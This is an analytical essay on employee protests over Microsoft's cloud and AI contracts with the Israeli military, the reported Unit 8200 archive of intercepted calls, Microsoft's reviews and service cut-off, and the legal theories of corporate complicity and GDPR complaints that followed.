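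On 4 April Aboussad and Vaniya Agrawal interrupted executives at Microsoft's 50th anniversary celebration, and both lost their jobs. Microsoft said in a statement carried by Fortune (2025) that it gave employees many ways to be heard but asked them not to disrupt business. In May an engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at Build, the company's annual developer conference.

The largest protests came that August. Current and former employees set up an encampment at headquarters on 19 August, which police dispersed. The protesters returned the next day, and police arrested 20 people. Later that month protesters occupied the office of Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and the company fired more of the workers involved, including Shan.

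### The Unit 8200 system

By then the workers could cite a much more specific allegation. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation of Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit. It drew on interviews with 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and on internal Microsoft documents that the Guardian had obtained. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* describes how the system worked.

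1. Unit 8200 intercepts Palestinians' phone calls in Gaza and the West Bank. On its own servers it could keep the calls of tens of thousands of people it had marked as suspects. The new goal was to store "a million calls an hour".
2. The unit sends the recordings to a customised area of Azure, separate from other customers' data. Its commander, Yossi Sariel, won Nadella's support for this at a meeting in late 2021. Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit daily to build it.
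3. Microsoft's data centres store the files. By July 2025 its servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel.
4. Officers play back and analyse the calls, including those of people who were not suspects when they spoke. Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the system to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza, and that it often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank.

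The reporters estimated that 11,500 terabytes was equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, based on storage size rather than a count of recordings. They could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200, since dozens of Israeli army units buy cloud services from Microsoft. Shan told the encampment that all of the data was Palestinian calls and texts, which goes beyond what the reporters found.

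The system's users had a serious reason for wanting it. Sariel's interest dated from a series of stabbings in 2015, many of them by Palestinian teenagers unknown to the security services, and several sources said the stored calls had since saved Israeli lives. But an archive of a whole population's calls contains something incriminating about nearly everyone. One officer said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked good enough grounds, the archive was "where they find the excuse". The same recordings were useful both for ordinary counter-terrorism and for arrests that would be an abuse under most legal systems.

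This is much stronger evidence of contribution than anything public about Nimbus. If the account is right, Microsoft's engineers built a special environment for an intelligence agency, which goes well beyond renting it ordinary storage. It is less clear what Microsoft knew. The leaked documents do not seem to state the project's final purpose. However, one intelligence source said that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary heard that the unit had run out of space for audio files. The source added that "you don't have to be a genius" to work out the rest.

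Microsoft replied that it had not known about the surveillance, that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, and that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for ten minutes. The Israeli military said after publication that Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data. Microsoft's own findings seven weeks later are hard to reconcile with the military's statement.

### Microsoft's three statements

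Microsoft (2025) published its first findings in May, before the investigation appeared, and added a note in August announcing a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling. Smith reported results of that review in September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, and Microsoft reported results in June 2026 in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*.

| | May 2025 | September 2025 | June 2026 |
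|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence examined | Interviews with dozens of employees, and documents | Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages | The same kind of business records |
| Finding | No evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken its terms | Evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Dutch storage and AI services | Factual findings unchanged |
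| Action | None | Microsoft disabled specified cloud storage and AI services for one unit | Five changes to governance |

Microsoft has never withdrawn its May finding on harm. Smith wrote about mass surveillance of civilians, which the company's standard terms prohibit, and did not mention airstrikes or arrests. Microsoft thus cut off services without accepting the most serious allegation. Smith did not say outright that the unit had broken the terms, only that Microsoft was acting "to ensure compliance" with them, but the Guardian's sources said Microsoft had told Israeli officials outright that there was a violation. According to the June 2026 report, Microsoft also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had been consistent with the terms, but the report does not include the ministry's answer.

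Microsoft and its lawyers never opened the ministry's files. Smith presented this as respect for customers' privacy, and reading clients' data whenever a newspaper accused them would also drive clients away. Microsoft could therefore establish that the ministry was using a lot of storage in the Netherlands, but not what was in it. Smith acknowledged that the company had relied partly on the Guardian's sources for information about the contents.

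The May review is harder to defend. Microsoft said then that it could not see software running on customers' own machines or the ministry's work on other companies' clouds. Neither limit explains why the review missed the evidence found in September, because the data was on Microsoft's servers and the evidence came from Microsoft's own records. The first reviewers either did not look at those records or did not see what they implied.

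Still, Microsoft suspended one unit's services, which Google may have agreed not to do under Nimbus. Microsoft called its dealings with the ministry a "standard commercial relationship" under its ordinary acceptable use terms, so it could do this without leaving the country or closing the ministry's account. It still supplies the ministry with software, professional services, Azure and AI services including translation, and helps protect Israel's networks from attack. Shan counted more than 600 remaining subscriptions. Human Rights Watch's *Palestine: Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) called the cut-off "an important first step" and asked for a comprehensive review of the company's business with Israeli authorities.

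The five changes in the June 2026 report concern how Microsoft manages such contracts from now on. The company promised:

- stronger checks before it signs national security contracts;
- a review of how it oversees employees who hold security clearances in certain countries outside the United States;
- periodic reviews of its acceptable use policies as circumstances change, with more human rights due diligence in conflict zones;
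- more guidance for employees on what the policies allow;
- a new channel, called Trusted Technology Review, through which employees can report concerns anonymously.

The review of clearances may be the most important change, because an employee who holds a foreign government's clearance may know what a project is for and be unable to tell the employer. Google's planned "Classified Team" in Israel would raise the same problem. The reporting channel goes a small way towards meeting the workers' fourth demand. None of the changes provides for the public disclosure or independent audit that workers sought in their second demand. Microsoft promised in August 2025 to publish its factual findings, but the June report describes them in a few sentences.

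### What moved Microsoft

Smith thanked the Guardian and did not mention the protests. Nisreen Jaradat, a fired employee, said Microsoft acted only because of the protests, pointing out that the decision came less than a month after those in August. Alvarez (2025), in *How Microsoft Workers Helped Halt a Major Contract With the Israeli Military*, calls the cut-off a concession the campaign won, but accepts that it would not have happened without the journalists.

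The dates suggest that the journalists' investigation, rather than the workers' protests, prompted the second review. Microsoft announced it on 15 August, nine days after the investigation appeared and four days before the encampment, so neither the encampment nor the sit-in can have caused it. More than a year of earlier campaigning had produced a finding of no evidence. Another fired worker, Anna Hattle, said the company published that finding the same afternoon workers delivered their petition. The petition can have affected the timing of the announcement at most, because interviewing dozens of employees must have taken longer than an afternoon.

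The protests probably made the investigation harder to ignore. Microsoft said it had begun the first review in response to concerns from employees and the public. In July 2025, 60 investors with $80 million in shares had also asked it to examine how it monitors customers who misuse its AI. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) attributes the pressure to employees, investors and human rights groups. The two explanations overlap, since some of the reporters' sources worked at Microsoft, though nothing public shows that they belonged to the campaign.

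Microsoft also acted on a narrower allegation than the campaign's, one it could check, at least in part, against its own records and contract. It did not accept that it was complicit in genocide or apartheid.

### Whether the work simply moves elsewhere

One objection to withdrawal is that a competitor will take the business and the surveillance will continue, so leaving ends only the company's own involvement. The Unit 8200 case largely supports this objection. Within days of the investigation, the unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands, according to Guardian reporting excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Intelligence sources described only a plan to transfer them to Amazon Web Services, though Alvarez wrote that much of the data had already gone to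 Amazon. Microsoft disabled the services about seven weeks after the investigation, which may have been too late to affect the recordings.

Israel Hayom reported, however, that changing provider would take time and technical effort, and that Azure had also given the unit real-time processing and advanced models for recognising patterns. Analysts thought the intelligence work used to prepare strikes might become less efficient in the short term, but did not expect it to stop. The unit might also have managed without any cloud company, at least for some of its data. One source told +972 that it would have been much cheaper for the unit to buy its own servers than to use Microsoft's.

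Microsoft's cut-off probably did little for the people whose calls Unit 8200 had recorded. That counts heavily against withdrawal if the aim is to prevent harm. It matters less to complicity, because a supplier that helps with a wrong has still helped, even if someone else would have done so. The case against withdrawal would be stronger if Microsoft had been using its position to restrain the unit, since leaving would then have given up some leverage. But the company said it had not known about the surveillance, in which case it could hardly have been restraining it.

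The organisers' better answer is that the decision could influence other companies. Hattle said it "sets a new precedent" for companies that often act together, and moving the work to another provider does become harder each time a large one refuses. Amazon has shown little sign of following. It did not acknowledge EFF's request for information about its work with Israel, and its later part in storing photographs of Palestinians suggests that the Israeli military still had another provider it could use.

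### The campaign after the cut-off

No Azure for Apartheid called the September 2025 decision "significant and unprecedented", according to SiliconANGLE (2025), but complained that Microsoft had disabled only a small subset of services for a single unit. The speaker at the San Francisco protest later that year called it "too little, too late".

Workers disrupted Build for the third year running on 2 and 3 June 2026, according to *Workers Protest Microsoft's Build Conference for Third Year in a Row* (2026), a campaign press release in The Arab Daily News. Microsoft published its final report the next day. The campaign does not seem to have answered the report point by point, but it kept to its first demand, which the report does not meet. In July a Microsoft technician in Italy resigned over the company's support for Unit 8200. According to the Israeli news site ynet, the technician told colleagues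 that they build Microsoft's technology and so have "the power and the responsibility".

On the anniversary of the August encampment, Nasr told KIRO 7 that the cut-off was "validation that direct action works" (*One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties*, 2026). Organisers again called on Microsoft to end its ties with the Israeli military. Microsoft replied that it had concluded its investigation.

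## The charge put in legal terms, December 2025 to December 2026

On 2 December 2025, seven legal and advocacy groups told Satya Nadella and Brad Smith in a letter that Microsoft and its officers could face criminal and civil liability for aiding and abetting Israeli crimes in Gaza. The workers had already argued that Microsoft ought to stop, and the letter added a legal reason. The signatories included SOMO, a Dutch research centre on multinational companies, and the campaign group Ekō.

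Their letter, the Abolitionist Law Center's *Notice of Exposure to Liability for Involvement in Grave Human Rights Violations* (2025), is a warning, not a lawsuit. It would mainly be useful as evidence that the executives who received it had heard the allegations. The groups also listed No Azure for Apartheid's protests among the events that had already informed Microsoft's leadership of the allegations. If a court accepts that, the protests would help prove what executives knew, whether or not they changed anyone's mind.

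The groups claimed that Microsoft had knowingly given help that substantially affected genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, and that it had broken European privacy law. They asked it to end the services involved, commission an independent investigation and compensate the people harmed. They also named several places where a case could begin.

| Route named in the notice | Who could start a case | Against whom |
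|---|---|---|
| Alien Tort Statute and Torture Victim Protection Act | Victims, in US federal courts | The company and its officers, according to the groups |
| State law on wrongful death, battery, false imprisonment and similar wrongs | Victims, in US courts | The company and its officers |
| US criminal law on genocide, war crimes and accessories | Federal prosecutors | The company and its officers |
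| International Criminal Court | The court's prosecutor | Individual officers |
| Universal jurisdiction, under which a country may try certain crimes wherever they happened | National prosecutors | Depends on the country |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law | Regulators, and people whose data the company handled | The company |

### Whom the law binds

International humanitarian law mainly binds the parties to a conflict, which are states and organised armed groups. It applies to suppliers chiefly through individuals, since a civilian executive who helps commit a war crime can be tried for it. American tribunals at Nuremberg convicted directors of Krupp and IG Farben but did not try the firms. The International Criminal Court also tries only people. Some countries also prosecute companies. French judges charged the cement maker Lafarge with complicity in crimes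 against humanity over payments to armed groups in Syria, and France's highest court upheld that charge in January 2024.

The groups wrote that corporations, like individuals, "have a legal obligation to adhere to international law", and cited the UN Guiding Principles. The principles cannot support that claim, because they are not binding and their own commentary leaves legal liability largely to national law. They can still matter indirectly, for instance if a judge uses them to decide what a careful company would have checked. Legislatures can also enact parts of them, as France did in 2017 with a duty of vigilance for its largest companies.

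### What a prosecutor has to prove

Aiding and abetting has three elements. Someone else must have committed a crime (the principal crime), the accused's help must have had a substantial effect on that crime, and the accused must have had the required state of mind.

The groups relied for the last two elements on *Furundžija*, a 1998 judgment of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Under that judgment, a helper who knows that the help assists a crime is guilty even without sharing the criminal's aim. The helper need not know which crime will follow, as long as they are aware that one of several will probably happen and one of them does. The Rwanda tribunal also applied a knowledge test. Neither tribunal required the help to be indispensable, so a supplier gains little by arguing that a competitor would have made the sale.

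Judges have disagreed about help given from a distance. In 2013 the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals chamber acquitted Momčilo Perišić, a former Yugoslav army chief who had supplied Bosnian Serb forces, because it required such help to be specifically directed at the crimes. Another panel of the same chamber rejected that requirement a year later. A court that revived it would find it hard to convict anyone for supplying general-purpose computing to a whole army.

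The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, is worded more narrowly and covers a person who assists "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. On the natural reading, that clause doesn't cover a seller who knows what the customer will do but only wants the money. A prosecutor might turn to a separate clause on contributing to a group's crime, under which knowing the group's criminal intention can be enough. The groups set out the knowledge test and then named the International Criminal Court without addressing the word "purpose", which is a serious gap in their case. Their own evidence points mostly to a commercial motive. They quote Microsoft's leadership as calling the military partnership "an incredibly powerful brand moment".

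The groups cite the Zyklon B case, the best-known precedent for suppliers. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried Bruno Tesch, whose firm sold the gas as a pesticide, and two of his employees. The prosecution had to show that the gas had killed Allied nationals, that the firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew the SS was using it on people. The court convicted Tesch and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and both were hanged. It acquitted Joachim Drosihn, a technician, after its legal adviser said that knowledge alone would not make him guilty if he had no power to influence or prevent the supply.

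So a product's innocent uses do not protect a seller who knows about the criminal one. Drosihn's acquittal is also relevant to employees who fear that they are complicit, since an engineer with no say over a contract is more like Drosihn than Tesch. But Zyklon B itself killed people, whereas a stored phone call can lead to a death only after an analyst interprets it and a commander acts on it.

A later Dutch case shows why the choice of crime matters. Frans van Anraat sold Saddam Hussein's Iraq a chemical used to make mustard gas. In 2005 a court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes but acquitted him of complicity in genocide, because prosecutors had not proved he knew of any genocidal intent. An executive might likewise know a military was committing war crimes without knowing that it meant to destroy a people.

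### What the International Court of Justice decided in January 2024

The groups wrote, inaccurately, that the International Court of Justice had found it "plausible" that Israel was committing genocide, a claim campaigners often make. South Africa had brought a case against Israel under the Genocide Convention and asked for emergency orders. On 26 January 2024 the court held that at least some of the rights South Africa claimed were plausible, including the right of Palestinians in Gaza to protection from genocide. Joan Donoghue, the court's president at the time, later told the BBC that the court had not decided that the claim of genocide was plausible.

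The court still found a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm to those rights, and ordered Israel to take all measures within its power to prevent genocidal acts, to punish incitement and to let in aid. It ordered further measures in March and May. South Africa filed its full written case in October 2024, and the court has yet to rule on whether Israel violated the Convention. Even a ruling against Israel would not make any supplier liable, because the case concerns a state's responsibility.

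The groups also quoted a California federal judge, who wrote that Israel's assault "may plausibly constitute a genocide". They did not mention that the judge dismissed the case, holding that the courts could not review American foreign policy.

In September 2025 a UN commission of inquiry went further than the court and concluded that Israeli forces had committed genocide. Its members are independent experts, not judges, so their findings are not legally binding, though a prosecutor could use their evidence. Israel denies committing genocide or practising apartheid. It says that it is defending itself against Hamas after the attack of 7 October 2023, that it tries to limit harm to civilians, and that the commission's report is false.

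In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, and Yoav Gallant, the former defence minister, for alleged war crimes and crimes against humanity. The warrants are probably the strongest public basis for saying that Microsoft's executives knew of credible allegations. But they fit the case against a cloud company less well than they first appear to, because the central allegation is starvation as a method of warfare, and an archive of phone calls has no obvious connection with blocking food.

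### Applying the elements to three services

The case against Microsoft differs for each thing it sold to the Israeli Ministry of Defense. The table applies the knowledge test to three of them, for the periods before and after the press reported on the Unit 8200 system on 6 August 2025.

| | Storing Unit 8200's intercepted calls | Ordinary office software | Cyber defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal crime | An unlawful strike or detention that relied on the calls | A crime by a unit that uses the software | A crime by a unit whose network Microsoft protects |
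| Substantial contribution | Arguable, because engineers customised the system | Weak in most cases | Very weak |
| Knowledge before the reporting | Disputed, and may differ from person to person | General allegations about the war | General allegations about the war |
| Knowledge after it | Hard to deny | Little changed | Little changed |

The principal crime is hard to establish, because recording a whole population's calls probably violates the right to privacy but is not in itself a war crime. A prosecutor would have to find a strike that relied on the calls and show that it was unlawful. According to the reporting that the groups cite, officers analysed calls made near planned strikes to see who was there. That could help an army kill someone unlawfully, but it could also be part of the check for civilians that humanitarian law requires. Detention may be an easier place to start, because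 unlawful confinement of people in occupied territory is a grave breach of the Fourth Geneva Convention and an officer had described searching the archive for an excuse to arrest someone.

The groups wrote that Microsoft's contribution was such that the scale and speed of the alleged genocide "would have been impossible" without it. They don't need to prove this, and the unit could apparently have bought its own servers, which weakens the claim. Their figures do show that the military's use of Microsoft's AI products was 64 times higher at the end of March 2024 than in September 2023, and that Microsoft sold the ministry 19,000 hours of engineering support for $10 million in the first nine months of the war. These figures would help a prosecutor only if some of those hours went into work that led to a crime.

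The mental element depends most on the date. An executive has to know that the customer is committing crimes and that this particular service assists them. Court orders and human rights reports had covered the first point well before August 2025, but they did not mention phone calls stored in a Dutch data centre. Microsoft told the Guardian that it had "no information" about the kind of data the unit planned to store, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Media response*. A court would want to know what particular engineers and managers had learned, since some reportedly heard about audio files and some had served in Unit 8200.

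After 6 August, nobody in charge of the contract could claim not to know of the allegation. But the unit seems to have moved its recordings within days, and Microsoft disabled the services in September, so the period in which Microsoft clearly knew of the allegation and still stored the calls may have been very short. What Microsoft learned in August cannot make help it gave in 2022 criminal. Most of any liability would therefore rest on the earlier years, for which proof of knowledge is weakest.

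Microsoft's limited access to customers' content makes it uncertain what the company knew. The workers' complicity argument and the UN Guiding Principles both cover a company that "should know", but failing to find out is not enough for this crime. A judge may infer knowledge when someone deliberately avoids an obvious truth. Respecting a client's privacy is different, but the two become harder to tell apart when a supplier has specific warnings and still does not ask the customer. Google's internal warnings about Nimbus would also fall short as proof of knowledge because they concerned a risk.

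For office software, the main obstacle is contribution, so further notice changes little. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a case under an anti-terrorism law, the US Supreme Court unanimously held that social media companies had not aided an Islamic State attack merely by running services that its supporters also used. A standard product is harder to judge when it is sold to a unit with a dangerous job. According to the groups, Microsoft supplies "communications and messaging services" to Ofek, the air force unit that manages a database of potential targets. The software is part of the operation if officers use it to pass on target lists, but it has almost no connection with a strike if they use it to arrange leave. Microsoft may be unable to tell how they are using it.

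Cyber defence is even further removed. It protects hospitals and power stations as well as armies, and keeping hackers out of a network rarely has a substantial effect on what its users do to other people.

All three cases are much weaker under the Rome Statute's purpose requirement. Even for the stored calls, a prosecutor would need evidence that someone at Microsoft wanted to make the crimes easier to commit.

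### Cisco v. Doe and the American courts

The groups' American civil claims relied heavily on a 2023 appeals court ruling against Cisco, the network equipment maker. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling on 23 June 2026 in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026). The plaintiffs were followers of Falun Gong, a religious movement that the Chinese government persecutes. They said that Cisco had developed surveillance technology that the authorities used to identify and catch them, and that torture, forced labour and killings followed. The case closely parallels the one against Microsoft because it concerns an American company alleged to have built a surveillance system for a foreign state.

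They sued under the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets federal courts hear a foreigner's civil claim for a violation of "the law of nations". The statute gives courts jurisdiction but does not say which wrongs a victim can sue for. In 2004 the Supreme Court left judges a narrow power to recognise new claims, but it has now held, by six votes to three, that they have no such power. Justice Barrett wrote for the majority that creating a right to sue is a task for Congress, and that these cases carry risks for foreign policy. Because victims cannot sue for the underlying violation, they cannot sue anyone for aiding it either.

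One plaintiff had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which does give a right to sue anyone who "subjects" a person to torture. The court held separately that this word does not cover people who only help, because Congress did not mention aiding and abetting. Justice Sotomayor dissented, and Justices Kagan and Jackson joined most of her dissent. Kagan and Jackson also agreed with the majority in part, so the vote on this second question may have been wider than six to three. The appeals court had ruled the other way on both statutes. It found that aiding and abetting was well enough defined and accepted in international law to support a claim, and that neither foreign relations nor deference to Congress justified refusing one.

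The US Supreme Court decided that victims cannot use these two statutes to sue a company or executive for aiding and abetting. It did not decide whether Cisco had helped to persecute anyone, and it did not change the international definition of aiding and abetting. Congress could reverse the ruling by passing a law.

Claims under state law remain, but a Palestinian family suing in Washington State would face difficult questions about causation, which country's law applies and judges' reluctance to rule on foreign policy. The federal criminal statutes also remain, but only the government can prosecute under them. The Trump administration is very unlikely to do so, since it has imposed sanctions on International Criminal Court judges and prosecutors over the case against Israel's leaders.

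### Complaints to European regulators

A complainant has less to prove under privacy law, because a data protection authority can order a company to stop processing data without finding that Israel committed genocide or that an executive knew of a crime. Two days after the notice, O'Carroll (2025) reported in *Complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland* that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties had asked the authorities in Ireland, where Microsoft has its main European base, to investigate. The complaint alleged that Microsoft had obscured evidence of illegal processing. That allegation could prove important because the recordings themselves had apparently gone. The Irish regulator does not seem to have announced a decision.

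In their notice, the groups argued that the GDPR protects people of any nationality whose data a company processes in Europe, and that nobody had a lawful basis for processing indiscriminately intercepted calls. They put the maximum fine at 4 per cent of annual turnover, or $11.27 billion.

Microsoft's duties under the GDPR depend largely on whether it was a "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, or a "processor", which handles it on someone else's instructions. The duty to have a lawful basis falls mainly on the controller. For the intercepted calls, the controller appears to be the Israeli military, and under official European guidance a foreign controller doesn't come under the GDPR merely by hiring a processor in Europe. As a processor, Microsoft would have narrower duties, such as telling its customer if an instruction appears to break the law. The maximum fine for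 breaching them is 2 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, or about $5.6 billion. The same guidance warns against letting Europe become a "data haven", which gives regulators some reason not to treat Microsoft's role as a processor as decisive.

On 7 December 2026 Ekō and The Rights Forum, a Dutch Palestinian rights group, filed an enforcement request against Microsoft with the Dutch data protection authority. According to *Israëlische apartheids-app voor Palestijnen draait op Nederlandse Microsoft-servers*, on Joop, a Dutch broadcaster's opinion site, the request concerns Al-Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to apply for Israeli permits to travel for work, medical care or family visits. Permit holders must prove they have returned to the West Bank by sending a selfie with their phone's location switched on.

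The evidence came from a whistleblower at Microsoft. Amnesty International's Security Lab examined it and confirmed that important functions of the app run on Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands. Federalna's *Grupe za ljudska prava optužuju Microsoft da omogućava izraelski nadzor Palestinaca* (2026), a Bosnian report based on reporting by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, adds that the app's permissions might allow round-the-clock tracking. The complainants called this a high-risk capability whose use is unproven.

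The complaint about the app is in one respect a better test of Microsoft's duties than the Unit 8200 archive, because it concerns a service that is apparently still running. The groups had also named the app in their notice a year earlier, so Microsoft can't say the allegation is new. The app has an administrative purpose, and a state may check that visitors leave when their permits expire. However, the International Court of Justice advised in July 2024 that Israel's restrictions on Palestinians' movement are discriminatory, and the complainants say the app collects more data than it needs and shares it with Israeli intelligence.

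Microsoft told Anadolu that it took the allegations seriously and would answer the regulator's questions. It also said that it does not monitor customers' workloads "for data protection reasons", which means it is citing privacy as its reason for not checking whether a customer is violating other people's privacy. But a regulator can require a processor to explain what it does for a customer without asking it to read the customer's files. Such an explanation from Microsoft would be more informative than anything campaigners have obtained.

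### The second notice

Also on 7 December 2026, several of the original groups and some new ones sent Microsoft a second warning. Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026) sets out their demands. They want Microsoft to publish the full factual findings of its Unit 8200 review, which it summarised in a few sentences in June. They also want an independent investigation of all its Israeli government contracts that may contribute to serious violations, and an end to any service that may do so. The demands now cover the West Bank, including East Jerusalem, as well as Gaza.

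The groups again said there was a "reasonable and credible basis" to conclude that the contracts contribute to atrocity crimes. That may be enough to open an investigation, but a criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt. None of the groups appears to have sued Microsoft over the claims in the first notice, and the Cisco ruling had since closed the civil route they relied on most. But the second notice makes it harder for executives to deny knowledge if they renew the contracts.

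The groups sent it the evening before Microsoft's annual meeting. Shareholders were due to vote there on a proposal for a report on how well the company's human rights due diligence works, including whether military customers misuse its AI and cloud services to violate international humanitarian law. According to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), the proposal had won over 26 per cent of the vote in 2025, and its sponsors' combined holding had since risen from $80 million to more than $300 million. The proposed report could help establish what Microsoft knows about its customers, which no court has yet examined.
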